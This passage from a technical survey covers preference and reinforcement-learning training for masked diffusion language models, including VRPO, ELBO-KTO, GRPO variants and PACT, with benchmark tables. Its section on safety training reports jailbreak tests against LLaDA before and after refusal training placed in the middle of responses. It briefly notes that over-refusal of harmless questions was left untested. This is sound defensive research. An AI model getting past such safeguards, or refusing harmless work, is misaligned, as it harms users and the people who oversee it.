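| AlignBench | Requests in Chinese, AI judge (out of 10) | 5.4 | 5.8 | 5.9 |
| MT-Bench | Conversation, AI judge (out of 10) | 7.2 | 7.1 | 7.3 |

VRPO improved all nine scores, while naive DPO lowered four of them. But VRPO used about eight times as much compute, so the table does not compare the methods at equal compute.

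Some of the gains may be due to chance. The researchers repeated the training with two more random seeds and evaluated all three runs on the six benchmarks that need no AI judge. The averages were 82.9 on GSM8K, 52.0 on HumanEval and 65.1 on IFEval, all with 95 per cent confidence intervals entirely above the original LLaDA's scores. The interval included the original score on GPQA and MBPP, and on MATH the original score was right at the edge of the interval.

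The gains also depend on the sampler. The table gives each model's score with its best sampler and response length. When both models instead used low-confidence remasking over the whole response, LLaDA 1.5 did worse than LLaDA on HumanEval (47.0 against 49.4) and IFEval (60.1 against 62.2). With random remasking, it did better on both by 4 to 5 points. This may be because raising the ELBO, which describes a model that fills in positions in random order, improves random-order generation more reliably than confidence-based generation.

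The data seems to matter at least as much as the method. The 350,000 pairs are private, so the researchers repeated the comparison on a public set of 10,000 pairs about mathematics. Naive DPO lowered the model's GSM8K score from 78.6 to 77.1, while VRPO raised it only slightly, to 78.8.

### Which parts of VRPO matter

The researchers also trained models with parts of VRPO switched off or reduced. They measured the score's variance separately by repeating the estimate eight times for each of 128 pairs.

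| n | Masking rates × masks per rate | Shared masks | Variance of the score | GSM8K | HumanEval | IFEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 × 1 | Yes | 44.0 | 80.1 | 50.6 | 63.9 | 13.5 |
| 4 | 1 × 4 | Yes | 7.3 | 81.4 | 48.2 | 64.8 | 13.8 |
| 4 | 2 × 2 | Yes | 4.7 | 82.3 | 48.8 | 66.2 | 13.4 |
| 4 | 4 × 1 | Yes | 2.2 | 82.8 | 51.2 | 66.1 | 13.9 |
| 8 | 8 × 1 | Yes | 1.0 | 83.3 | 52.4 | 66.2 | 14.3 |
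| 4 | 4 × 1 | No | 2183.7 | 82.0 | 47.0 | 65.8 | 15.6 |

The variances are in the order the theory predicts, although the measurements look rough. Using eight samples instead of one should divide the variance by eight, from 44.0 to 5.5, but the measured value is 1.0.

Sharing masks has by far the largest effect on the score. At n = 4, it reduces the variance by a factor of about a thousand, from 2183.7 to 2.2. Without it, the estimated score of a pair typically misses the true value by more than 40. This is a large error, because a score of 4 already means that the policy has learned the pair well. The resulting bias is visible in the training loss, which stayed below about 1 in runs with shared masks and reached the tens in runs without them.

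Training works despite this much noise because errors in the score affect the update only through the factor σ(−ŝ), which always lies between 0 and 1. The researchers also measured the variance of the gradient, using one layer as a stand-in for the whole network. It was 2.5 with shared masks and 10.6 without them, a factor of about four, compared with a factor of a thousand for the score. With shared masks but only a single masked sample, the gradient variance was 13.0, higher than without shared masks, even though the score was far more accurate.

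This helps explain why shared masks have only a modest effect on the benchmarks. Naive DPO and the first row of the table both use one masked sample and differ only in whether the models share masks. Across the nine benchmarks, sharing improved four scores, lowered four and left one unchanged. At n = 4, sharing masks helped most with programming, raising HumanEval from 47.0 to 51.2. Drawing more masked samples brought steadier improvements but required more compute, whereas sharing masks requires no extra compute. Each row comes from a single training run, so differences of a point or less mean little.

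The Arena-Hard results do not fit the theory, because the setting with by far the noisiest score achieved 15.6, the best in the table and better than LLaDA 1.5 itself. *LLaDA 1.5* suggests that VRPO improves optimisation but does not guarantee better generalisation, and that separate masks may expose the model to more varied patterns in the data.

Chance is at least as good an explanation. Arena-Hard has 500 prompts, so a score near 14 has a sampling error of about 1.5 points, before counting any variation in the judge or the training run. The researchers left the benchmarks with AI judges out of their repeated runs, so nobody knows how much this score varies from run to run. Naive DPO also used separate masks and scored only 11.9, which would be odd if separate masks were a clear advantage.

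Noisy scores may also push the policy further from the reference model, much as a smaller β would, because they keep giving weight to pairs that the policy has already learned. This could improve results on open-ended requests and worsen results on programming, which would match the pattern in the table. Measuring how far each policy drifted from the reference model would help test this.

It is also unclear how many masked samples larger models need. Bie and colleagues trained the 16- and 100-billion-parameter versions of LLaDA2.0 with DPO on 1.5 million pairs, using β = 0.1 and only one masked sample per ELBO. Because these models write in blocks, their ELBO predicts the hidden tokens of each block with all earlier blocks visible. Training on more pairs averages out the noise in the updates but does not remove the bias. The models did well on benchmarks, but they had also gone through other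 kinds of fine-tuning, so it is impossible to tell from their scores how much DPO contributed or whether more samples would have helped.

### How human the feedback was

*LLaDA 1.5* says it aims to align the model with human preferences, but people were only one source of its training signal, and perhaps a minor one. The researchers collected preference pairs internally, removed personal information, offensive content and duplicates, and used reward models to rank the rest and select the best. They then replaced some of the preferred responses with outputs from leading language models. They do not specify who or what made the original judgements. Human judgement may have entered indirectly, through the reward models, even where no person compared the two responses.

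The paper shows two example pairs. In one, the prompt asks the model to choose between three statements and answer entirely in capitals, and only the preferred response uses capitals. In the other, the preferred response answers a multiple-choice question about the water cycle correctly and explains the answer, while the rejected response gives only the wrong letter. Neither pair requires a judgement of taste. Such pairs usefully teach a model to follow instructions and answer correctly, but they are a weak test of whether DPO can teach a diffusion model what people like.

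The gains are also harder to interpret when the preferred responses come from stronger models. Raising the probability of a stronger model's answers is partly imitation, so supervised training on the same answers might have produced some of the improvement in mathematics. A comparison with a model fine-tuned only on the preferred responses would separate the effect of imitation from that of preference training.

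The evaluation involved no human raters either. Programs or answer keys can score six of the nine benchmarks, and a version of GPT-4 judged the other three. The results show that DPO with ELBOs can transfer the preferences in a dataset to a diffusion model, but not whether people would prefer LLaDA 1.5's responses.

### Learning from single responses

*Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization*, by researchers at LinkedIn, adapts Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), which learns from single responses marked good or bad, to diffusion models. The method, ELBO-KTO, estimates for each response

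h = B(y) − B_ref(y)

which measures how far training has raised the response's ELBO. It then applies KTO's loss, with b, the average of h over the current batch, as the level that good responses should exceed and bad ones should stay below.

The batch average b replaces the policy's average drift from the reference model, which the original KTO estimates by pairing prompts with responses to other prompts. For a diffusion model, each such pair would need extra ELBO estimates, whereas the batch average uses only values of h that the trainer has already computed. The trainer treats b as a constant when computing the gradient. The paper proves that b minimises the noise in h − b among baselines that are the same for the whole batch.

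In KTO, a response has the most influence when h is close to b, where the loss curve is steepest. With β = 0.1, a response whose h is 50 above or below b has less than 3 per cent of that influence, even if it is on the wrong side of b. DPO, by contrast, gives the most weight to the pairs that the policy ranks most wrongly. KTO's weighting makes it less sensitive to wrong labels, but noise in h can move a useful response into the flat part of the curve, where it has almost no effect on the policy. To reduce this noise, ELBO-KTO uses VRPO's separate masking rates and shared masks.

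The researchers also compute the reference model's ELBOs once, before training, so that they don't have to keep both models in memory. They count half as many passes per example as DPO needs, but an example is one response instead of two, so the number of passes per response is the same.

The researchers trained LLaDA on two public datasets. The first, kto-mix-14k, has about 13,500 labelled training examples, and they used eight masked samples for each. The second, UltraFeedback-Binary, has 61,100 training pairs, which they split into separate good and bad responses, with four masked samples for each. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini then compared LLaDA's responses after training with the original model's responses to the same held-out prompts. Each pair was presented in both orders, and a tie counted as half a win.

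| Responses compared with LLaDA's | Win rate on kto-mix-14k | Win rate on UltraFeedback-Binary |
|---|---|---|
| ELBO-KTO | 65.9% | 62.3% |
| LLaDA 1.5 | 57.2% | 60.3% |
| Good responses in the dataset | 70.1% | 61.6% |
| Bad responses in the dataset | 47.3% | 40.0% |

Without the batch average, the win rate on kto-mix-14k was 5 to 9 points lower in all three settings the researchers tried. They also removed some of the good or bad examples and adjusted the weights to compensate. Removing good examples did considerably more harm than removing bad ones.

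Training on UltraFeedback-Binary raised the GSM8K score from 79.5 to 82.8, similar to the average gain for LLaDA 1.5. Scores on four other benchmarks changed by less than a point. Because the data is public, other researchers can repeat the experiment, which makes it useful evidence for preference training with ELBOs in general.

ELBO-KTO has higher win rates than VRPO, but the difference in training data means that these results do not show it is the better method. ELBO-KTO was trained on examples from the same datasets that supplied the test prompts, while LLaDA 1.5, the model trained with VRPO, used a different mixture. The ELBO-KTO paper says that the results are not directly comparable. A fair test would train both methods on the same responses, in pairs for VRPO and as separate examples for ELBO-KTO.

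The datasets also differ from the real feedback that motivates the method. Both are paired datasets whose comparisons were replaced with good and bad labels, and UltraFeedback's ratings come from GPT-4. Real thumbs-up data would be less balanced and less consistent, since most users rate nothing and those who do have different standards. A second judge, GPT-4.1 mini, gave nearly the same win rates, but it comes from the same company as the first. The researchers leave human evaluation to future work.

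### Preferences over denoising steps

Borso, Paglieri and colleagues (2025), in *Preference-Based Alignment of Discrete Diffusion Models*, derived a similar loss by applying DPO to the steps by which a diffusion model produces a response. They assigned a reward to the whole denoising path and penalised drift from the reference model along it. The drift along the path is never less than the drift in the finished responses. The usual DPO derivation then gives a preference score that compares path probabilities under the trained and reference models, averaged over the paths that could have led to each response.

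Preference data contains no such paths, and sampling them from the model for a given response is infeasible. Borso and colleagues instead sample paths from the masking process used in training. Because the logarithm of a path's probability is a sum over steps, they can estimate it from a single random moment on the path. They then let the steps become infinitely small and describe the model by the rates at which it moves between states.

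For a masked diffusion model the rates simplify, because both models remove masks at the same overall rate and differ only in which tokens they put there. Each response then contributes

(1/t) · Σ [ log p(yᵢ | x, z) − log p_ref(yᵢ | x, z) ]

where the sum covers the hidden tokens of the masked response z, and p and p_ref are the predictions of the two denoisers. This is the difference between two ELBO estimates from one shared masked sample. The method therefore amounts to DPO with ELBOs, n = 1 and shared masks, and with the same masking rate for both responses in a pair.

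In this derivation, the bias that *LLaDA 1.5* attributes to noisy scores is the gap between a loss and an upper bound on it. Borso and colleagues first derive a loss with the average over maskings inside −log σ, then move the average outside so that they can train on one masking at a time. Because −log σ is convex, this can only increase the loss. Minimizing an upper bound is a legitimate way to train, but the bound is useful only if it is fairly tight, so there is still reason to reduce the noise.

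Borso and colleagues tested the method only on a toy problem. A small model learned to write whole numbers as strings of ones followed by zeros, and the preference data favoured odd numbers over even ones. After training, more than 90 per cent of the strings represented odd numbers. The share of correctly formed strings fell at first, then rose slightly above its starting level. This confirms that the loss works as intended, but generating these strings is much simpler than generating language.

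### Matching differences in reward

DPO uses only labels showing which of two responses is better. If the data also contains numerical rewards, training can use the size of the difference between them. In the ideal policy under the penalised objective, the gap between two responses' log-probabilities, measured relative to the reference model, equals the gap between their rewards divided by β. *Energy Matching based Preference Learning for Diffusion Language Models* (Shankar, 2026) presents EMBR, which trains the policy by minimising the squared difference between these two quantities. EMBR can learn from responses generated by any model.

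Shankar also objects to using ELBOs in DPO, because the difference between two ELBOs is neither a lower nor an upper bound on the difference between the log-probabilities. Lowering a loss built from such differences therefore does not guarantee a lower true loss. EMBR's strongest version combines the ELBO with an upper estimate to find the range in which the true difference should lie, then minimises the worst-case loss within that range. The upper estimate has the same form as the one in *SPG*, which is itself an approximation, so EMBR's guarantee is not strict in practice.

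The experiments with fixed data provide little evidence about learning from preferences. Shankar used automatically scored answers to mathematics and programming problems, with no human judgements. On GSM8K, EMBR reached 68.5 per cent and DPO with ELBOs 58.2 per cent, but LLaDA without this training scored between 68.7 and 78.2 per cent, depending on the response length. Shankar also attributes a VRPO score of 63.9 per cent to the *LLaDA 1.5* paper, which reports 83.3 per cent.

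## Online reinforcement learning from a reward

In online reinforcement learning, the policy generates responses throughout training and a reward function scores them, whereas direct preference optimisation learns from a fixed set of responses. The model can find good responses that no dataset contains, but the trainer has to estimate probabilities for every new batch.

### One training step

Most of the methods below follow the same routine as diffu-GRPO, which Zhao and colleagues introduced in 2025 as the first policy-gradient method for masked diffusion language models:

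1. The policy generates a group of responses to one prompt.
2. The reward function scores each finished response, for example 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.
3. The trainer subtracts the group's average reward. If one response in four is correct, the advantages are +0.75 for that response and −0.25 for each of the others. Zhao and colleagues leave out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which they say biases the update.
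4. The trainer estimates the probability of each response.
5. The trainer updates the policy so that responses with positive advantages become more likely and those with negative advantages less likely.

Generating responses is expensive, so the trainer usually repeats steps 4 and 5 several times before it collects new ones.

The update relies on a standard result: the gradient of the expected reward is

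E[ A · gradient of log π(y | x) ]

where the average runs over the policy's own responses. In the first update on a batch, the current policy is still the one that generated the responses. The probability ratio ρ is then 1, and the term ρA in PPO and GRPO has exactly this gradient. In later updates the ratio corrects for the fact that the responses came from a slightly older policy.

When every response in a group is wrong, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. *Beyond On-Policy Exploration* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this can matter on small Sudoku puzzles, where LLaDA's first attempts earned an average reward of only 0.08. After training with the method from *SPG*, the model filled in 26.8 per cent of the empty cells correctly, but the same method reached 94.0 per cent when the prompt included three solved puzzles.

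Lee and colleagues avoided the problem by adding two responses from a stronger autoregressive model to every four of LLaDA's own, which raised the score to 91.2 per cent. This required a change to step 3. When all six responses were compared with a single average, LLaDA's own nearly always fell below it. Training then made almost everything LLaDA wrote less likely, and its responses shrank towards zero length. Comparing LLaDA's four responses only with each other prevented this.

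### Estimates for the whole response

Diffu-GRPO uses the one-pass estimate, which hides the whole response. For each response of L tokens it maximises

(1/L) · Σ min( ρᵢA, clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A ) − β · KL

where ρᵢ is the estimated probability of token i under the current policy divided by its estimated probability under the old one. The trainer therefore evaluates three models with one pass each: the current and old policies for the ratio, and the reference model for the KL penalty.

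Zhao and colleagues trained a separate copy of LLaDA for each of four tasks. One was GSM8K, and another was MATH500, a set of 500 problems from the MATH benchmark. In Countdown, the model has to combine three given numbers into a target number. The Sudoku puzzles have four rows and four columns. Some copies first went through supervised fine-tuning on 1,000 worked solutions. With responses of 256 tokens, the scores were:

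| Training | GSM8K | MATH500 | Countdown | Sudoku |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (LLaDA) | 76.7 | 32.4 | 19.5 | 6.7 |
| Supervised only | 78.8 | 32.6 | 14.5 | 8.5 |
| Diffu-GRPO only | 79.8 | 37.2 | 31.3 | 12.9 |
| Both | 81.1 | 38.6 | 32.0 | 16.7 |

Diffu-GRPO improved LLaDA on all four tasks at all three response lengths tested, so even a crude probability estimate can apparently produce useful updates.

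Later methods replaced the one-pass likelihood estimate with the evidence lower bound (ELBO). *Improving Reasoning for Diffusion Language Models via Group Diffusion Policy Optimization* calls the one-pass estimate severely biased and uses a lower-variance estimate of the ELBO. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* treats the whole response as a single action and uses the ELBO for its probability. LLaDA2.1's developers also use an ELBO. *Boundary-Guided Policy Optimization for Memory-efficient RL of Diffusion Large Language Models* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reduces the memory used by the ELBO's masked samples.

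The ELBO works less well for responses that training should discourage, because it is only a lower bound. *SPG* starts from the objective

average of A · log π(y | x)

which has the gradient given above. Take a response with a log-probability of −100 and an ELBO of −110. If its advantage is +0.75, it should contribute −75 to the objective, and with the ELBO it contributes −82.5. The computed objective is too low, which is safe. Raising the ELBO above −100 would force the log-probability up as well.

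If the advantage is −0.25, the response should contribute +25, but with the ELBO it contributes +27.5. Training can raise this to +32.5 by lowering the ELBO to −130, even if the log-probability stays at −100. As in the "New York" example, the probability of a response can even rise while its ELBO falls.

An upper bound reverses the inequality. If the bound is −90, the bad response contributes +22.5, which is again below the true +25. *SPG* therefore uses a lower bound for responses with positive advantages and an upper bound for those with negative advantages, so that its objective never exceeds the true one. Once training lowers the upper bound to −104, the log-probability must be −104 or lower. A smaller drop in the bound, such as from −90 to −95, does not guarantee any decrease, because the log-probability could stay at −100. The strength of the argument therefore depends on how tight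 the bound is.

*SPG* derives an upper bound on the log-probability with a constant term that is the same for every model. The trainer drops this constant because it does not affect the gradient, so the resulting estimate is not guaranteed to lie above the log-probability. It does for "New York", where the simplest version of the estimate is log 0.6 + log 0.3 = −1.71, compared with a true value of −1.97 and an ELBO of −2.07. With few masked samples, the upper estimate also makes training less stable, so for bad responses the recommended version averages it with the ELBO.

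*SPG* compares four ways of treating bad responses, with scores averaged over three response lengths:

| Treatment of bad responses | GSM8K | MATH500 | Countdown | Sudoku |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore them | 77.4 | 32.7 | 45.5 | 68.8 |
| ELBO | 80.9 | 37.4 | 67.1 | 82.4 |
| Upper estimate | 81.6 | 36.7 | 69.3 | 86.1 |
| Average of the two | 83.1 | 38.4 | 69.9 | 90.0 |

Learning from bad responses produced the largest gain on every task. Replacing the ELBO with the average added another 1 to 8 points. The flaw in the ELBO seems real, but the method worked despite it.

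The masking pattern also affected scores. LLaDA generates in blocks here, so its partial responses rarely have gaps scattered throughout. *SPG* imitates this by leaving earlier blocks almost entirely visible, masking part of one randomly chosen block and hiding all later ones. This scored 69.9 on Countdown, compared with 62.8 for ordinary random masking. With the upper estimate alone, the difference was 24 points. On MATH500, the two masking methods differed by at most 1.5 points.

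The objective in *SPG* contains no probability ratio and no drift penalty, so the trainer needs estimates only from the current policy.

### Learning from individual denoising steps

Whole-response methods apply the same advantage to every part of a response, including good steps in a failed solution. *Diffusion-State Policy Optimization for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) adds finer-grained credit assignment to diffu-GRPO and *SPG*. It samples several continuations of the same unfinished response and updates the model on the tokens they fill in. This improved both methods on mathematics and puzzles with the same training compute.

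Other researchers work with the denoising path instead of the finished text. *d2*, for example, estimates the probability of the whole path. Zhan (2025), in *Simple Policy Gradients For Reasoning With Diffusion Language Models*, treats each denoising step as a separate action, in a method called AGRPO. In outline, the quantity to maximise for each response is

A · Σₖ Σ log p(yᵢ | x, zₖ)

where the outer sum runs over the steps and the inner sum over the tokens revealed in step k. A response can take more than a hundred steps, so AGRPO evaluates a sample of them and scales up the result in a way that keeps the gradient unbiased.

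AGRPO's published settings also use GRPO's clipped ratio, but apply it to individual steps. They have no drift penalty, so the trainer doesn't need a reference model, only probabilities from the current policy and the policy that generated the response. Tokens are revealed in random order, so the formula can leave out the probability of choosing which positions to reveal.

The ICML version of *Simple Policy Gradients for Reasoning with Diffusion Language Models* reports gains over LLaDA of 59.4 points on Countdown and 69.7 on Sudoku. The Countdown result is uncertain because Singh and Belilovsky scored 42.2 when they reran the published code, compared with 79.7 in the current version of the paper and 40.0 in an earlier one. They could not explain the difference.

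AGRPO still gives all the steps of a response the same advantage. In October 2026, Singh and Belilovsky introduced PACT, which estimates how much each step contributed. It learns a score f(z) for every unfinished response z, and this score should be high if the response is likely to end well. The method builds on the same mathematics as DPO. For the ideal policy under the penalised objective, each step satisfies

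log( probability of the step / its probability under the reference model ) = f(z′) − f(z)

where z is the response before the step and z′ the response after it. The ideal score is the logarithm of the average of exp(r/β) over all the ways in which the reference model might finish the response. Singh and Belilovsky use β = 0.1, so a perfect answer with reward 1 has a score of 10. If revealing two tokens raises the score from 4 to 7, the policy should make that step e³, or about 20, times as probable as the reference model does. A step that leaves the score unchanged should keep its original probability, even if the final answer is correct.

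For each sampled step, PACT minimises

( u − [ f(z′) − f(z) ] )² + ( f(z) − r/β )² + ( f(z′) − r/β )²

where u is the sum of log p(yᵢ | x, z)/p_ref(yᵢ | x, z) over the tokens revealed in the step. The first term makes the policy agree with the change in score. The other two pull the scores towards the reward that the finished response received. For a finished response, the score is simply set to r/β. A small network attached to the denoiser computes the scores during training, and the developer can discard it afterwards.

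These scores differ from the ideal ones. If an unfinished response has an even chance of earning a reward of 1 or 0, its ideal score is log( (e¹⁰ + e⁰)/2 ) = 9.3, but PACT's target averages 5. If the next token decides the outcome and the reference model picks the right one half the time, the right token raises the ideal score by 0.7, which correctly corresponds to doubling that token's probability. It raises PACT's target score by 5, which would require multiplying the probability by about 150. A probability of one half can't increase that much, so the terms of the loss conflict and training ends in a compromise. Singh and Belilovsky chose this target because estimating the ideal one would require extra responses from the reference model or a noisier calculation.

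For each sampled step, the trainer runs the current policy on the states before and after the step, and the reference model on the state before it. Singh and Belilovsky sample 16 of the 128 steps in each response. Sampling 64 made little difference to accuracy but more than doubled the time per update.

With responses of 256 tokens, PACT raised LLaDA's accuracy by 9.9 points on GSM8K (to 89.1), 12.0 on MATH500 (to 44.4), 55.7 on Countdown (to 79.9) and 72.6 on Sudoku (to 99.5). It reached AGRPO's best GSM8K score after 28.6 GPU-hours, compared with 53.4 for AGRPO.

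The experiments are stronger evidence that PACT works than that scoring each step is the reason. AGRPO differs from PACT in several other settings, and so does TraFL, a related method that applies one such condition to the whole response. A better test would compare PACT with a version that uses a single advantage per response and is otherwise unchanged. Singh and Belilovsky also tried training the choice of positions, which lowered GSM8K accuracy from 89.1 to between 87.7 and 88.6.

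### Weighted likelihood

Small errors in log-probabilities become larger errors in probability ratios. If the difference between two log-probabilities is off by 0.5, a ratio that should be 1 comes out as 1.65. *wd1* (Tang, Dolga and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by removing the ratio. It derives the policy that maximises an objective with penalties for drift from both the old policy and the reference model. It then trains the model to imitate that policy by raising the log-probability of each response with a weight that depends on its advantage.

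Such weights are always positive, so even bad responses would become more likely. If all four responses in a group were wrong, training would reinforce all four equally. The wd1 loss therefore includes a second set of weights that pushes in the opposite direction. It is the average over the group of

( w⁻ − w⁺ ) · log π(y | x)

where w⁺ is proportional to exp(ψA), w⁻ is proportional to exp(−ψA), and each set of weights adds up to one. The constant ψ controls how strongly the weights respond to the advantage.

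When one of four responses is correct and ψ = 1, w⁺ is 0.48 for the correct response and 0.17 for each wrong one, while w⁻ is 0.11 and 0.30. The net weight, w⁺ − w⁻, is +0.37 for the correct response and −0.12 for each wrong one, almost exactly half their advantages of +0.75 and −0.25. For small advantages, wd1 is therefore close to the plain policy gradient and differs from diffu-GRPO mainly in having no ratio or clipping. With larger values of ψA, the best and worst responses receive most of the weight.

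The loss uses diffu-GRPO's one-pass estimate of the log-probability. Each update needs this estimate only for the current policy, instead of for three models. Tang, Dolga and colleagues report 51.2 per cent on Countdown (16 points above d1) and 76.4 per cent on Sudoku (58.8 points above d1), without prior supervised fine-tuning.

An extension called wd1++ also scores and trains on the rough drafts of the whole response that the denoiser produces at every step, which the sampler normally discards. It reached 84.5 per cent on GSM8K and 44.2 per cent on MATH500 after only 20 training steps.

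Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reasoning for Diffusion LLMs via Distribution Matching Policy Optimization*, use a similar loss in their method, DMPO, but for a different purpose. The usual drift penalty averages over the policy's own responses, so a policy can do well by repeating one kind of good response. DMPO averages over the responses of the ideal policy instead, which penalises the model for every kind of good response it fails to produce. The basic loss for each response is

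−w · ELBO(y | x), with w proportional to exp( r/α + log P_ref − log P_old )

where α plays the role of β in the penalised objective. P_ref and P_old are the probabilities of the response under the reference model and the model that generated it, for one particular filling order. The weights for each prompt add up to one.

DMPO therefore still contains a probability ratio, but only inside the weight, where its gradient isn't needed. The trainer evaluates all three models but computes gradients only for the current policy. It can also reuse older responses, because the weights correct for which policy generated them. Zhu and colleagues found that the basic loss fails with small batches, so they subtract a baseline from the weights. They report gains of up to 66 per cent over the base model.

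### Which results can be compared

The published scores are not directly comparable because they come from different set-ups. Before any reinforcement learning, LLaDA with 256-token responses scores 16.8 on Countdown in *SPG*, 19.5 in *d1* and 24.2 in Singh and Belilovsky's tests. On Sudoku it scores 6.7 in *d1*, which gives no examples in the prompt, and 27.7 in *SPG*, which gives three. Two sets of experiments compare several methods under the same evaluation.

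The first is in *SPG*. It includes *d1* and wd1, both without supervised fine-tuning; UniGRPO, a version of GRPO that uses an estimate similar to the ELBO; and LLaDA 1.5, which learned from preference pairs instead of rewards.

| Method | GSM8K | MATH500 | Countdown | Sudoku |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA | 77.2 | 32.4 | 16.8 | 27.7 |
| LLaDA 1.5 | 80.5 | 32.2 | 21.1 | 26.9 |
| Diffu-GRPO | 80.6 | 36.0 | 30.9 | 32.5 |
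| wd1 | 81.5 | 37.4 | 52.3 | 32.1 |
| UniGRPO | 82.5 | 37.4 | 43.0 | 67.0 |
| SPG | 86.1 | 40.0 | 70.7 | 94.0 |

LLaDA 1.5 matches diffu-GRPO on GSM8K but scores much lower on Countdown. This is weak evidence about preference training as a method, because LLaDA 1.5 is one general model, while the others were trained separately for each task.

In the second set, Singh and Belilovsky compared PACT with three methods whose code was public, giving each the same number of rollout batches:

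| Method | GSM8K | MATH500 | Countdown | Sudoku |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA | 79.2 | 32.4 | 24.2 | 26.9 |
| AGRPO | 85.1 | 37.2 | 42.2 | 83.2 |
| wd1 | 84.4 | 38.6 | 60.9 | 32.1 |
| DMPO | 85.2 | 38.6 | 76.6 | 42.4 |
| PACT | 89.1 | 44.4 | 79.9 | 99.5 |

PACT scores highest on every task, but its lead over DMPO on Countdown is only about 3 points. AGRPO may be at a disadvantage because its published settings train it on longer responses revealed in random order, while the test used 256 tokens and revealed the most confident positions first. The Sudoku score for wd1 is identical to the one in *SPG*, so it may not come from a new run. That score is far below the 76.4 per cent that Tang, Dolga and colleagues report.

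The two tables use similar test settings but are hard to combine. The Countdown score for wd1 differs by almost 9 points between them, and the GSM8K score for untrained LLaDA differs by 2. PACT's 3-point lead over SPG on GSM8K is therefore weak evidence that PACT is the better method.

Both comparisons also report the best test score among many checkpoints (versions of the model saved during training), which makes every method look somewhat better than it is. Singh and Belilovsky saved a checkpoint every 25 batches, or 36 per run.

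### From correct answers to human preferences

Nearly all these experiments use rewards that a program can check. Singh and Belilovsky reward a GSM8K response for the required format and a matching final answer. A Countdown response must use the given numbers and reach the target, and a Sudoku response earns credit for each correctly filled cell. Ma and colleagues distinguish this kind of training, known as reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, from RLHF.

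The training step stays the same when a learned model of human preferences supplies the reward, but the scores behave differently and some of the methods' design choices become riskier.

A reward model rarely gives two different responses exactly the same score, so groups with no learning signal nearly disappear, which would help with the problem Lee and colleagues ran into. But many of the score differences will be noise. Four responses with scores of 2.01, 2.00, 2.00 and 1.99 are practically equal, yet GRPO's original formula gives them advantages of +1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4, the same as for scores of 10, 5, 5 and 0. Leaving out the division by the standard deviation, as diffu-GRPO does, avoids this.

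Learned rewards also have no natural scale. Wd1 and DMPO put the reward inside an exponential, so doubling all the scores can change which responses dominate the update. PACT rescales every reward to lie between 0 and 1, which is easy when the reward measures correctness but less obvious when it measures human preference. A reward model trained on comparisons may add an arbitrary offset to all its scores for a given prompt. Subtracting the group average removes this offset, but PACT's small network would have to learn to predict it for each prompt.

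A learned reward also makes the reference model more important, because the reward becomes less reliable as the policy drifts, while an arithmetic answer can still be checked reliably. Diffu-GRPO explicitly penalizes drift from the reference model, and PACT, wd1 and DMPO build the reference model into their targets. AGRPO's published settings and the objective in *SPG* do neither, so a developer using them with a learned reward would probably want to add a drift penalty.

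Scoring drafts, as wd1++ does, may also work poorly with a reward model. A program can check the final number even in a garbled draft, but a reward model trained on finished responses may give that draft a meaningless score. PACT avoids this problem by learning its scores for unfinished responses from the rewards of finished ones.

DMPO aims to cover many kinds of good response, which seems better suited to tasks judged by taste than to arithmetic. A request for a poem has many good answers, and a policy that always writes the same kind of poem has lost variety, which a test of correctness would not detect.

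Progress is also harder to measure with a reward model than on GSM8K, where the training reward and the test score measure nearly the same thing. A rising reward shows only that the policy scores higher on the reward model, so people have to judge whether the responses have improved.

### Safety training on the middle of a response

In *Where to Start Alignment?*, Xie, Song and Luo (2026) use a form of reinforcement learning to train a diffusion model to refuse harmful requests. Safety training for autoregressive models tends to affect mainly the first few words of a response. Xie and colleagues argue that the middle matters more in a diffusion model, because the denoiser uses the text on both sides. They therefore train LLaDA to place a refusal between the 20th and 60th tokens, followed by a marker that ends the response.

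The reward is unlike the ones above. For each harmful question, the trainer picks one refusal and one harmful continuation from two prepared sets of sentences. The reward is

(highest log-probability of the refusal) − (highest log-probability of the harmful continuation)

where each maximum runs over the possible positions in the middle of the response. A drift penalty with β = 0.05 protects the model's other abilities. The method needs no reward model, and Xie and colleagues describe no scoring of generated responses. In this respect it is closer to preference training on prepared examples than to online reinforcement learning.

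They trained on 3,000 harmful questions, which took about 12 minutes on two A100 chips. They then tested eight jailbreak methods on two benchmarks, using two automated judges. Against the original LLaDA, 57 to 80 per cent of attempts succeeded, depending on the method, benchmark and judge. Training on the middle tokens reduced this to 2 to 15 per cent, while the same training on the opening tokens reduced it only to 22 to 36 per cent. This is good evidence that the position of the trained tokens matters for LLaDA.

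Other abilities declined slightly. GSM8K accuracy fell from 69.8 to 68.3 per cent, general knowledge from 66.4 to 65.9 and programming from 32.8 to 30.4. These benchmarks do not test whether the model had begun to refuse harmless questions that resemble harmful ones, a common side effect of safety training. Xie and colleagues note that some of the protected responses are incoherent because a refusal appears in the middle of a text that began differently. These responses do not help with the harmful request, but people would probably prefer a clear refusal from the start.

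## Where the memory and compute go

Xie and colleagues' safety training took 12 minutes on two chips, but most of the other training runs were far larger. LLaDA 1.5 needed about 405 GPU-hours of preference training, and online reinforcement learning can take longer. *Efficient Token-Level Policy Optimization for Masked Diffusion Models via Velocity Alignment* (2026) reports that its own method took about 42 hours on eight H20 chips to train LLaDA. It estimates about 153 hours for JustGRPO, which trains the model as if it wrote from left to right, by extrapolating from a run that reached step 200 after 121 hours. Memory often determines which settings a trainer can use, because a run that exceeds the chips' memory stops at once, while a slow run can still finish.

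### Costs that all language models share

Updating all 8 billion parameters of LLaDA with Adam, the usual optimiser, requires storing two running averages for each parameter, one of its gradient and one of the gradient's square. Trainers commonly run the network in 16-bit numbers but keep these averages and a master copy of the weights in 32-bit numbers, which take twice the space.

| Item | Bytes per parameter | Memory for 8 billion parameters |
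|---|---|---|
| Policy weights, 16-bit | 2 | 16 GB |
| Gradients, 16-bit | 2 | 16 GB |
| Master copy of the weights, 32-bit | 4 | 32 GB |
| Adam's two averages, 32-bit | 8 | 64 GB |
| **Policy in total** | **16** | **128 GB** |
| Reference model, 16-bit | 2 | 16 GB |
| Reward model of the same size, 16-bit | 2 | 16 GB |
| Value network of the same size, trained | 16 | 128 GB |

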